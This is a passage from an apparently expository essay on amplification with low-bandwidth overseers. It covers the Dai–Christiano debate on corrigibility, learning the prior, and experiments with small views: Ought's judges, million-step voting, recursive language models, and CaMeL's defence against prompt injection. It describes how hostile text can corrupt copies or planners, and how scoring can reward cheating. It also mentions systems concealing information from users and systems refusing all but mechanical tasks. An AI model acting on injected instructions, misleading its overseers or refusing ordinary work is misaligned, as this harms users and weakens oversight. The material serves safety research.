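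2. Much of this idea is tacit, so a person can apply it fully only to a whole request in its context.
3. The overseer has to apply it while dividing a request into smaller tasks.
4. With small inputs, the copies also divide up the work of dividing, so no copy sees enough to apply the idea.
5. The group can't safely relearn the idea from outside.

Christiano would accept that the scheme relies on human helpfulness, since his whole case depends on it. Dai supported the claim that this helpfulness is tacit by describing what he does when he tries to be helpful. He forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that respects the request, the user's values and, above all, the user's control. He could not fully explain how he forms that picture or how he balances the three considerations.

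Understanding a request also takes tacit skill. Suppose the manufacturer with the supply contract asks for a cheaper supplier. Any sensible adviser knows that the manufacturer doesn't want one that will soon go bankrupt, but a copy that sees only "find a cheaper supplier" has no reason to check for that. Dai expected such an overseer to be too literal and, worse, not to notice when it had misunderstood, because someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

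Dai saw two problems with having the group relearn all this from texts, recordings and conversations with people, as it would relearn French. First, the early copies would contribute little except obedience to literal instructions, so it was unclear what amplification added to ordinary machine learning on the same material. Second, the group would have to choose between large and small inputs for its outside teachers, just as it did for the overseer. Large inputs may corrupt the teachers, so that the group learns a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small ones would prevent the teachers, like the overseer, from applying their tacit knowledge. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in any way that was clear to him.

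Christiano's main reply was that Dai expected corrigibility to guarantee things that depend on competence. As with the bank break-in, an agent that misunderstands its user has only made a mistake, and it would have to do something like conceal information to be incorrigible. He thought it much more plausible that a system could reliably avoid such acts than that it could avoid every misunderstanding.

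Christiano divided the problem into three steps. The designers should first make the system reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, then find out whether that is enough for its remaining errors to shrink over time, and finally make it competent enough for this correction to begin. He thought Dai's worries mostly concerned the last step. For that step, he hoped for a small set of basic abilities that would grow with the group, so that a large group could model its user and detect ambiguities even though its members could not. He was not optimistic about finding a set that was already good at these things.

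Dai then conceded that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a note at the top of his post saying that the two used the word differently. He also argued, reasonably, that Christiano's own list of what a corrigible agent does included helping people clarify their preferences and keep effective control of their resources, which seems to take at least human skill. Once the word no longer covered that skill, Dai had no strong view on whether a small corrigible set of abilities existed.

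After this concession, the argument no longer shows that corrigibility can't be learned, but the problem of skill remains. Dai pointed out that until the group became competent, it would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or make frequent mistakes like the bank break-in, and few people would call that an aligned AI. Another participant shared this concern and argued that a well-meaning system must at least recognise which of its actions matter a great deal to its user, which depends on seeing the world as people do. Christiano thought simple signs would usually be enough. For example, it takes great sophistication to judge whether a permanent, binding agreement is a good one, but very little to notice that it is permanent and that someone should ask first.

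Perhaps the most useful way to judge the dispute is Saunders's point that a group's lack of skill at being corrigible leads to disaster only if the group is much better at acting in the world than at understanding its effect on the user. If small inputs damage both abilities equally, the result is a weak system that does little harm. Dai's argument would be most worrying if helpfulness depended on tacit knowledge more than other abilities do. Nothing in the exchange shows this, including the face and translation examples. Dai asked whether the two sides could settle the question without building such an AI, and suspected that clear results would appear only after a great deal of amplification.

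### Human transistors

Saunders also thought that Dai underestimated what people could do in advance. A copy may read only a few words while it works, but nothing limits how much the human can prepare beforehand. AI safety researchers could spend years writing an overseer's manual that explained how small questions can go wrong, and test the overseers with queries designed to mislead them. Then it would matter less whether one person could find an ambiguity in 15 minutes than whether a research community could train people to find it.

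Dai asked what such training could consist of. If the copies can't use their natural sense of what a user means, the manual has to replace it with explicit steps. The copies then work as "human transistors", each performing a mechanical operation in a procedure someone else designed. He argued that anyone who could write that manual could write a computer program instead.

Christiano gave two reasons for using amplification anyway. First, a correct procedure may be hopelessly slow, for instance because the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the input, and repeated distillation can turn it into a fast model. Second, people who see very little can still express much more than hand-written code. A copy that reads "could 'bank' mean a riverside?" can use a lifetime's knowledge of English, which no programmer has to write down as rules. He considered the gain in speed more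 important.

But a gain in speed doesn't require a human, so, as Dai observed, a hand-written program could replace the overseer from the start. Christiano agreed, and put the chance of that outcome at about one half if amplification works at all. Dai also asked whether some other method might speed up the program equally well. Christiano knew of none that would keep up with ordinary machine learning, but would have been happy to use one.

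The other reason still gives the human a role, and its force depends on what people can tell the group in a few words. Saunders suggested word meanings as an example. In a world without dictionaries, preparing a person to list the meanings of a word would take much less effort than writing a dictionary. Dai answered that dictionaries exist and weren't very expensive to make. He asked how a group whose overseer was an expert in French could translate at least as well as the best machine translators. The only way he could think of was for each person to play one neuron in a copy of the machine translator, which would make no use of the overseer's French. Christiano thought the copies could do better by working through meanings, as he had described. Neither could demonstrate the answer, because the tree of questions for even a short text is far too large for anyone to write out.

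### A small core for reasoning

Christiano uses "core for reasoning" to mean a set of questions and answers that is enough to build intelligence of any level. If people are universal, a core must exist, because everything a person could ask in a lifetime forms one. Finding a small one is hard, and he thought it would require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had.

Christiano considered it a natural problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theoretical foundations of AI. One of MIRI's questions was which decision theory, or account of how an agent should choose between actions, is right. Christiano expected a core to describe how people go about answering such questions, a subject he called metaphilosophy, rather than to contain the answer. If amplification works well, he gave about a 50 percent chance that it would use an explicit core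 that people understand, and the same chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would make it much easier to verify that the trained system behaves as intended.

Saunders thought that low bandwidth required people to solve several hard problems before training could begin:

- They must learn to split tasks into very small pieces in a way that is both corrigible and capable enough, though the group may lose some human abilities.
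- They must define corrigibility precisely enough to judge whether a particular way of splitting a task preserves it.
- They must understand metaphilosophy well enough to express it as a procedure for copies that are no better than lookup tables.

He described the last of these as finding an algorithm, perhaps far too large to run, whose output would be the answers MIRI was looking for. For decision theory, the algorithm would have to specify what makes a theory good, which theories to consider and how plausible each one is initially.

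High-bandwidth overseers could leave much of this until the system was running. For a hard decision, helpers could summarise the relevant considerations for a capable person, who might decide well without any theory of decisions, at least if the situation was not too strange. People make most of their important decisions this way. A low-bandwidth scheme has no such person to consult, so somebody has to make good judgment explicit beforehand.

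Saunders therefore thought it misleading to say that a low-bandwidth AI learns to reason from humans, because humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that explicit reasoning. This weakens a common reason for optimism about amplification, that a system built from human judgment would share human common sense and find solutions people can follow.

A commenter on Dai's post was less troubled by this, because people already do mathematics by explicit steps and nobody thinks the result less human for it. The commenter thought that if groups reasoning explicitly could do better than intuition given enough resources, their work might also be easier to predict and check, but that if they couldn't, the whole scheme was in serious trouble. Dai replied that a low-bandwidth overseer must use explicit steps even where intuition is better. The commenter later moved closer to Dai's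 view, coming to think that the tasks would be so small that the system would need an immense amount of structure, much of which people might never understand.

### Searching for knowledge that people can use

In 2020, Christiano proposed another way around tacit knowledge, called "learning the prior". A prior is what someone believes before they see the evidence. He thought that neural networks start from the wrong prior, so they need too much data and can learn the wrong thing from it. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gave a simplified version based on work that she and Christiano had done at OpenAI. The method searches for a written account of what can be learned from the data, which people then use to answer new questions, rather than trying to break a skill into parts.

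Her example uses a collection of dog photographs, D, labelled by breed, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A second collection, D′, is unlabelled and includes huskies on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture indicate a husky, because this rule fits D perfectly, and then misclassify huskies on grass. The people available to label D′ know what dogs are but don't know the breeds.

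The method looks for a set of instructions, Z, with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see any data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who believes the instructions would give to the correct label y for the photograph x, and the sum runs over all the photographs in D. Suppose one version of Z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another describes it as white pixels near the bottom of the photograph. Both fit D equally well, so their sums are the same. If people find the dog description 1,000 times more plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

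People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of D′, and a model learns from these labels to label the rest. Human beliefs about dogs guide the generalization from snow to grass, so the model only has to handle photographs like the ones it trained on. During the search, other models learn to imitate the human judgments, because people could not score every version of Z against every photograph.

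The same method could apply to translation. D would contain French sentences with their English versions, and Z might be a grammar, a dictionary and a list of idioms. Nobody would have to explain how a fluent speaker translates. The search would look for the text that best helped a person reproduce known translations, one sentence at a time. For harder subjects, Christiano imagined that Z might be as large as a library. Copies of the overseer, or two debaters, could cite small parts of it, and the human would need to understand almost none of the rest. A model would produce the library on demand as a tree of objects, each unpacking into slightly simpler ones, so the overseer could work much as in meta-execution. Barnes also discussed how the technique could add to debate on the podcast AXRP.

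Barnes called it a research proposal more than an algorithm, and much of it is still open. A program can't improve a long text like Z by small numerical adjustments, as it can a network, so searching for a good Z may be much harder than ordinary training. People could suggest changes to Z, and a model could learn to imitate their suggestions, but nobody has shown that this would keep the method competitive. People also judge the plausibility of even simple claims badly, and Z may contain thousands that depend on one another. Barnes would ask them only which of two versions is more plausible, which is easier but doesn't remove the errors they share.

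A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that the final model could also fail in rare cases. Suppose the model trains on N human answers, then answers 10N questions itself, with a 1 in 10N chance of causing a catastrophe on each question. It would have about a 90 percent chance of completing training without a catastrophe, and then a 63 percent chance of causing at least one in use. Christiano agreed that good average behaviour does not rule this out and that the designers would need further methods to guard against it.

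The most important difficulty with tacit knowledge is that it may be impossible to put into words. Barnes thought it would probably be much harder to explain the differences between dog breeds than to show someone examples, and she doubted that anyone could write usable instructions for predicting how proteins fold. She gave the example of a blind person who has to label the photographs. Written instructions would have to take this person through the image pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are and then what shapes they form. An overseer who is allowed to see only six to 24 pixels is in nearly the same position.

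Her alternative was to let Z include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. One note might be that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. The blind labeller could then learn that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat were active, and conclude that the dog was a husky. Such a network could also answer Dai's question about Anna and Clara, because nobody would have to describe in words how their faces differ.

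However, people must trust notes that may be false. A part that detects snow would fit D just as well under the label "husky". Barnes hoped that people would reject such a network as implausible once they saw snow activate the husky detector without ears, tail or coat. But they would have to understand the network well enough to notice this, and the blind labeller uses the network to avoid following every step.

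Some evidence suggests that people can learn visual knowledge from a network. According to Barnes, a team at OpenAI learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring pictures that show what parts of image networks respond to. *L WISE* reports a controlled test of a related idea, in which a model chose training images for novices by difficulty and altered them to make the categories easier to recognise. The novices' accuracy improved by 33 to 72 percent relative to a control group with the same number of practice trials, and their training took 20 to 23 percent less time. These learners looked at whole pictures, so the results are encouraging for overseers who can see a great deal, but an overseer limited to a few pixels could not learn this way.

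It has since become practical for a program to improve a language model's instructions by trial and error. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) studied a method in which one model reads examples, responses and scores, and rewrites the instructions for another. The program keeps the instructions that score best. If the scoring rewards some form of cheating, the instructions should describe it in plain English, where people can find it. A commenter on the paper saw big similarities to imitative generalisation. An important difference is that the program selects instructions by their score alone, while Barnes's method also requires people to find them plausible.

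Readable text does not always record everything a model knows. A comment under *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that a human-readable knowledge base would be enough if designers could make the model act only on the information in that knowledge base. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a model that has learned a lot from other sources.

The search for Z also brings back the danger that small inputs were meant to prevent, because it selects text that people find plausible, whether the text is true or only persuasive. By Christiano's measure, choosing the best of a billion versions applies about 30 bits of selection to what people read, already above the lower mark of 27 bits, and a useful search would probably consider far more versions. Copies that read only short extracts from Z would have some protection against a misleading passage, but they would find it harder to judge whether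 the whole account makes sense, and the method depends on that judgment.

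## Experiments with small views: what they cost and what they protect

A full test of the trade-off would limit what each worker reads, compare the group with someone who reads everything, and let an opponent try to turn the workers against the task. The closest experiments each did part of this. The earliest used people and mainly measured how much less capable a group was when each worker had a small view. Later ones used language models, which made it practical to split a task into a million steps. Some software now also restricts what a model reads to protect it from hostile text.

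### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. A programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans worked with Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people can solve hard problems in small, separate pieces.

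The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. These figures may exaggerate the relay's inefficiency because the volunteers spread their time unevenly. Fifteen of the puzzles passed through five people or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work. Because the players had little practice at the relay and nobody rigorously compared it with solo work, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that it was probably less efficient.

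Time was the only limit on what a player could read. One participant remembered ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on the same puzzle, and a single wrong line of code was still there at the end because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large program. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for.

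The result is relevant to Saunders's question about solving a textbook problem in short turns, and it is discouraging for small groups without training. However, players in the relay worked one after another, so none could hand parts of a puzzle to several helpers at once, as an overseer in amplification would. A universal group might also need far more than 41 members. The experiment had no opponent, so it provides no evidence about security.

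### Judges who could not read the whole text

Ought first asked people to complete tasks by splitting them up, and found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of work. It turned to checking answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking is often easier than producing an answer, and that experts or trained models can supply the answers to check.

In these tests, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, one of whom was honest while the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest in which a different judge chose between the experts' replies. Neither expert could misquote the review, so the judges could rely on quotations.

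At Shannon's rate for long passages, 650 characters carry roughly 400 to 850 bits, which puts these judges between Saunders's two kinds of overseer. Unlike the relay, the test had an opponent, the dishonest expert, who only tried to mislead the judges. Misled judges were still trying to choose the right answer, so the test covered false reports but not corruption.

Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Participants did not develop good strategies as they played, and Ought's staff also found it hard to devise any. The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 questions over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This makes a contest much shorter, but it works only if the honest expert can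 tell which branch will expose the deception.

A later experiment replaced the conversation with a fixed argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked an expert to read a film review and make a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, while a second expert chose quotations that undermined the subclaims. Each judge saw and assessed only one step. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

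The researchers compared three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges assessed the claim from its subclaims, and others assessed each subclaim from quotations.

| Depth | Most text for or against the claim that one judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
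| 0 | None | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 400 characters | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 600 characters | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judgments of the experts who read the whole review counted as correct, so a full reader would score 100 percent by definition. At depth 2 the group missed more than half of the true claims but accepted only one false claim. Even this result is optimistic, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after they had seen the data. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent. The experiment also doesn't show that a deeper argument helps, since depth 2 got 34 of 49 claims right and depth 1 got 33 of 51, and some judges at depth 2 had more to read.

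Requiring every step to pass makes it easy to reject true claims. The arguments at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. If judges correctly passed each sound step 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would accept only about 64 percent of sound arguments of that length. Ought found that judges often disagreed about the same step, so the actual share of sound arguments rejected could easily be higher.

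Some of the mistakes came directly from the small view. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer called them "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations, but the full review showed that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across about 5,000 characters of text, so no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a long description of one character's bad day conveyed a favourable view of the film, but no single sentence did, so judges who saw short extracts had little reason to accept a true claim about the reviewer's opinion.

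Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. In one case, the first expert showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film had reached audiences abroad, then concluded that the reviewer was glad about its political message. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Better rules might have fixed this mistake. The impression a reader gets from a whole paragraph, which the judges lost, is closer to the tacit knowledge in Dai's translation example.

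The general task is probably harder than the experiment suggests, because Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. The experiment does show that people who see only a few hundred characters can catch some bad arguments, including ones that an expert built to support a false claim. It provides no evidence that groups of such people already match a person who reads everything.

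### A million steps with very little to read

Language models can perform far more small steps than volunteers can. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

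2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

In an earlier study that Meyerson and colleagues built on, leading models had to write out the whole solution. They succeeded on up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

Meyerson and colleagues made a separate model call for each move. Each call contained the rules, a short strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, and both went into the next call. Each call contained nothing else from the solution, and it needed no pointers because the whole position fitted into it.

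The rules and the strategy were the same in every call, so they resemble the training a human overseer receives in advance. Only the position and the previous move changed. Each of the 20 disks can be on any of three pegs, and the rules fix their order on each peg, which gives 3²⁰ legal positions, or about 32 bits. The previous move adds at most 7 bits. Each call contained less than 40 bits of new information, which is close to Christiano's lower figure of 27 bits and much less than Ought's judges read.

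A small view does not prevent errors by itself. At the observed error rate of roughly one in 1,000, a million calls would almost certainly contain a mistake. The researchers therefore asked the model for each move repeatedly, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

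To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Because every winning sequence has such a counterpart, the overall chances have the same ratio.

For a task of s moves, the probability that every move is correct is

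(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose each sampled move is correct with probability p = 0.999 and the task takes s = 1,048,575 moves. If an answer needs a lead of only k = 1 to win, there is no real vote, and the chance of a perfect solution is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The chance rises to 35 percent with k = 2 and 99.9 percent with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with a small, inexpensive model, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

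Voting would take much more computation if each call made many moves. A model that is right 99 percent of the time on one move produces a correct run of 100 moves about 37 percent of the time and a correct run of 1,000 moves about four times in 100,000, so useful votes become very rare as runs get longer. Small steps therefore help reliability amplification, because independent workers can easily agree on an answer of one short move.

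Like simpler voting, the method fails when votes share errors. If p fell to 0.4 at one step, the right answer would win with k = 3 only 23 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But in the full solution, more steps started with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce, and one ordinary-looking position needed 18 rounds of voting. An ordinary program reduced these shared errors by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

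Nobody tested the system against deliberate attacks. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the voting as redundancy against random error and excludes ordinary debate between models from its theory, because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggested, plausibly but without testing it, that narrow steps would also make it easier to audit models and harder for them to collude.

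The other important limit is that the researchers supplied the decomposition. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only other legal move, and a short program could follow it perfectly. This is a clear example of Dai's objection about human transistors. The researchers acknowledged that code could solve the puzzle and said they wanted to separate following a plan from finding one.

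They also ran a small test in which models had to find the plan themselves. Some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and 95 percent of six-digit ones, which was better than a single call to the same model. There are well-known ways to split up a multiplication, so this is only a first step toward the open-ended tasks that amplification is meant for.

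### Long texts that the main model does not read

A long text, such as a contract or a collection of documents, does not come with a list of steps for working through it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model decide how to divide the text. The text is stored in a variable in a programming environment, and the main model at first sees only facts such as the text's length, a short opening extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into passages and sends them to other models. It can store their answers in new variables without reading them.

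Such a variable works much like a pointer in meta-execution. The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues limited reading to improve performance rather than to keep the model safe. The main model can print parts of the text and see a shortened version of the output, and a helper can read almost any passage that fits in its memory. Both are high-bandwidth workers that can leave most of the text unread.

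The researchers compared three arrangements of GPT-5 on four tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about collections of computer code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers depend on several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must consider nearly every pair of entries. The helpers were copies of GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

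| Task | Length of text | Score when GPT-5 received the text directly | Score with the text in a variable and no helpers | Score with the text in a variable and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 could take in about 272,000 tokens, so it could not read the whole text in BrowseComp-Plus or some of the CodeQA questions. Those comparisons show that a group can handle material too long for one reader. The last two rows are better evidence about small views, because there GPT-5 had the whole text and still did worse than the version that sent passages to weaker helpers. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43 on OOLONG and from $0.16 to $0.33 on OOLONG-Pairs.

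These results weaken the assumption that seeing more always preserves more ability. A model's accuracy falls as its input grows, especially if the answer depends on many parts of the text, so dividing the work can gain more accuracy than it loses. People also lose track of details in long documents, though the experiment did not measure this. The tasks suit division, since someone can classify one entry without seeing the others. The result could differ for a text whose meaning depends on an overall impression, like the film review.

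How the model divides the work matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. Its overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 percent when it could write code and call helpers, but the gains came mostly from logic and chess, and its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 percent and the overall score to 65.6 percent. In mathematics, then, the model benefited from delegating only when people had worked out part of the decomposition in advance.

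Adding layers gave mixed results. On OOLONG-Pairs, letting helpers call further helpers raised GPT-5's score from 58.0 to 65.5 with one extra layer and 76.0 with two. With Qwen3-Coder, one extra layer lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26. Qwen3-Coder often made coding errors, and each helper that wrote its own code could repeat them.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the method with other models. One layer of helpers raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1 percent, but adding a second layer led to endless extra calls and malformed answers. On a simple task of finding one item in a long text, the same model's accuracy fell from 100 to 70 percent and its time per answer rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. These figures are rough because they come from one run of 20 questions per condition, but they agree with the original finding that deeper trees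 help only when each worker is reliable enough.

Researchers have since studied models that divide their own reasoning in a similar way. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a design in which a model can pause, pass a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself and continue when the answer arrives. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this design to study what such models learn. While running, a copy reads only the text of its own subproblem, and it returns only an answer to its parent. This structure is close to that of HCH, but the parent reads the answer, so a harmful answer could still reach it.

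### What each extra layer loses

Zhang and colleagues measured final scores. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, tried to measure how much information disappears as it passes up a tree. The paper models a task as N separate findings at the bottom of a tree. If a worker receives b items, each one survives into its summary with probability

r(b) = C b⁻ᵟ.

Here δ describes how quickly a worker overlooks items as their number grows, and C is the chance that a single item survives one summary. With k layers that all have the same number of branches, the expected number of findings that reach the top is

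Cᵏ N¹⁻ᵟ.

The number of layers affects only the first factor. A worker with a shorter list overlooks fewer items, but each finding must survive several lists, and the two effects cancel exactly. With 1,000 findings and two layers, for instance, each worker handles about 32 items, and 32⁻ᵟ × 32⁻ᵟ is about the same as 1,000⁻ᵟ. Only the loss C from each extra summary remains, so on this model smaller views can never deliver more findings to the top.

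Rong He estimated δ from records of 600 research sessions in which an AI agent searched the web and chose pages to read. The estimate was 0.34, and an agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. The estimate for C came from 550 searches that returned exactly one result. The agent's next message mentioned that result 57 percent of the time. Other records, from multi-agent systems, suggested that about one in 16 instructions between agents went wrong. Together, these figures imply that each added layer keeps about 54 percent of what would otherwise have reached the top.

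With 1,000 findings, a single agent would carry forward about 55, a two-layer tree about 29, and a three-layer tree about 16. But the top agent would read only about 32 items with two layers and 10 with three, instead of 1,000. Rong He argued that having the top agent read less is the real benefit of delegation, because its memory lasts for the whole task, while an error in a helper's memory disappears with the helper.

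That last step assumes that helpers do not pass on their errors. Suppose one item in 1,000 is an attack. An agent that reads all 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of reading at least one attack. If every corrupted helper copied the attack into its summary, an agent that read 32 summaries would have the same 63 percent chance, because the summaries draw on the same 1,000 items. If helpers passed the attack on only 5 percent of the time, the risk would fall to about 5 percent. The protection therefore depends on what the summaries can carry, the quantity q in the earlier model of corruption, and giving the top agent fewer items to read does not protect it by itself.

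The measured loss is also open to question. An agent that ignores an irrelevant search result has lost nothing useful, so the 57 percent figure may greatly overstate the damage. The estimate for misunderstood instructions depends mostly on one software system, as Rong He acknowledged. The records came from agents working normally, so nobody varied the number of layers to test the effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better on OOLONG with helpers than when it read everything itself, which seems to contradict the claim that dividing a task cannot improve the result. A likely explanation is that their system does not have to summarise the helpers' answers. It can store them all in a variable and use ordinary code to count or compare them, so no answer has to be left out to save space. Rong He's model allows for this, because extra layers can help if workers keep nearly everything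 up to some number of items. If this explanation is right, amplification would lose much less information by passing results between copies through pointers, as in meta-execution, than by having each copy write a summary for the one above it. This works only for results that simple operations can combine, which excludes, for example, judgments about the tone of a contract.

### A planner that never reads the documents

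Companies that let AI assistants read email already face a version of Christiano's problem. A document may contain instructions to do something the user never asked for, which security researchers call prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to protect against prompt injection by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a later system based on CaMeL, describes how the original works.

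Suppose the manufacturer asks an assistant to send the signed contract to the address in the supplier's latest letter. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the letter, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan.
3. When the plan needs the address, a second model reads the letter and extracts it. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a label that records where it came from and who may see it.
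4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a set of rules checks the labels and either permits or blocks the action.

The planner passes the address along without reading it, as a copy in meta-execution does with an unopened pointer. The reading model has no such protection and may see an entire hostile letter. Even if the letter corrupts that model, CaMeL prevents it from giving the planner new instructions or adding a step to the plan.

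Separating the two models does not protect the information they exchange. If the letter contained a false address, the plan would send the contract to the wrong person even though its steps had not changed. The labels and rules deal with this case, for example by blocking a confidential contract from going to an address that came only from an outside letter. This protection depends on how good the rules are, and somebody must write them for each kind of action.

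False content can still reach the user when no rule forbids it. If the manufacturer asks what the contract says about late delivery, a model that has read the contract has to answer. A misleading clause could cause that model to give a false summary, and a label showing the summary's source would not correct it. In amplification terms, CaMeL keeps the top of the tree uncorrupted and in control of its actions, but the reports it receives can still be false.

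The separation also rules out some useful behaviour. The adviser with the supply contract asked about delays on the road only after learning how the contract defined "delivery". A planner that never sees the replies can ask that question only if its plan already allowed for such a definition. A request to follow the instructions in a letter is even harder to handle, because the planner cannot know what the instructions are. An overseer in amplification chooses new questions in response to earlier answers, so complete separation would remove much of what makes the overseer useful. The recursive system of Zhang and colleagues keeps this flexibility by letting the main model look at results, but hostile text in those results can then reach the model.

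The boundary also depends on the software around the models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to analyse in advance where information may flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that a program can check a plan before the plan runs. This strengthens the rules about what the assistant does, but the check cannot determine whether a summary of a contract is accurate.

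### The results side by side

The table sets out how closely each design resembles amplification with small views.

| Design | What one worker read and what it passed on unread | Result | Opponent | What follows for amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay by Goldhaber and Evans | Anything that fitted into ten minutes; nothing passed by pointer | 4 of 40 puzzles solved | None | Short turns need self-contained tasks that someone has prepared |
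| Album reviews by Ought | At most 650 characters; experts held the full review | No reliable success | An expert who argued for a wrong answer | Checking can also need very large trees |
| Film reviews by Ought | One step of an argument; other steps went to other judges | At best 69% correct, against the verdicts of full readers | Experts who supported false claims | Small views catch some bad arguments but lose context |
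| Towers of Hanoi by Meyerson and colleagues | Less than 40 bits of new information; no pointers | 1,048,575 correct moves, where single models failed after about 63 | None | Very small views are enough to carry out a known procedure |
| Recursive models by Zhang and colleagues | Short extracts for the main model and longer passages for helpers; the rest stayed in variables | 56 against 44 on OOLONG, and 58 against 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs | None | Pointers can increase ability when a task divides well |
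| Agent records analysed by Rong He | Search results and other agents' reports; no pointers | An estimated 54% of findings kept per added layer | None | Long chains of summaries may lose much of what the copies find |
| CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* describes it | The planner read only the request; outside data stayed in variables | Hostile text cannot add steps to the plan | The design assumes one | A strict boundary can protect the overseer's control, but not the truth of the answers |

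## Whether both requirements can be met, and designs that try

None of these experiments produced a group that both matched a capable reader on open-ended work and withstood an attack on its members. To judge whether any design could do both, it helps to separate two senses in which people say a scheme "scales".

### Two meanings of "scales"

A scheme scales in ability if the systems it trains keep up with unaligned systems as learning methods improve. It scales in safety if the group keeps trying to help its user as the designers add copies and rounds. Saunders's main objection to high-bandwidth oversight was about safety. One of his points in favour of low-bandwidth oversight, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, was Christiano's claim about ability, that low-bandwidth oversight would work with any distillation algorithm, however capable.

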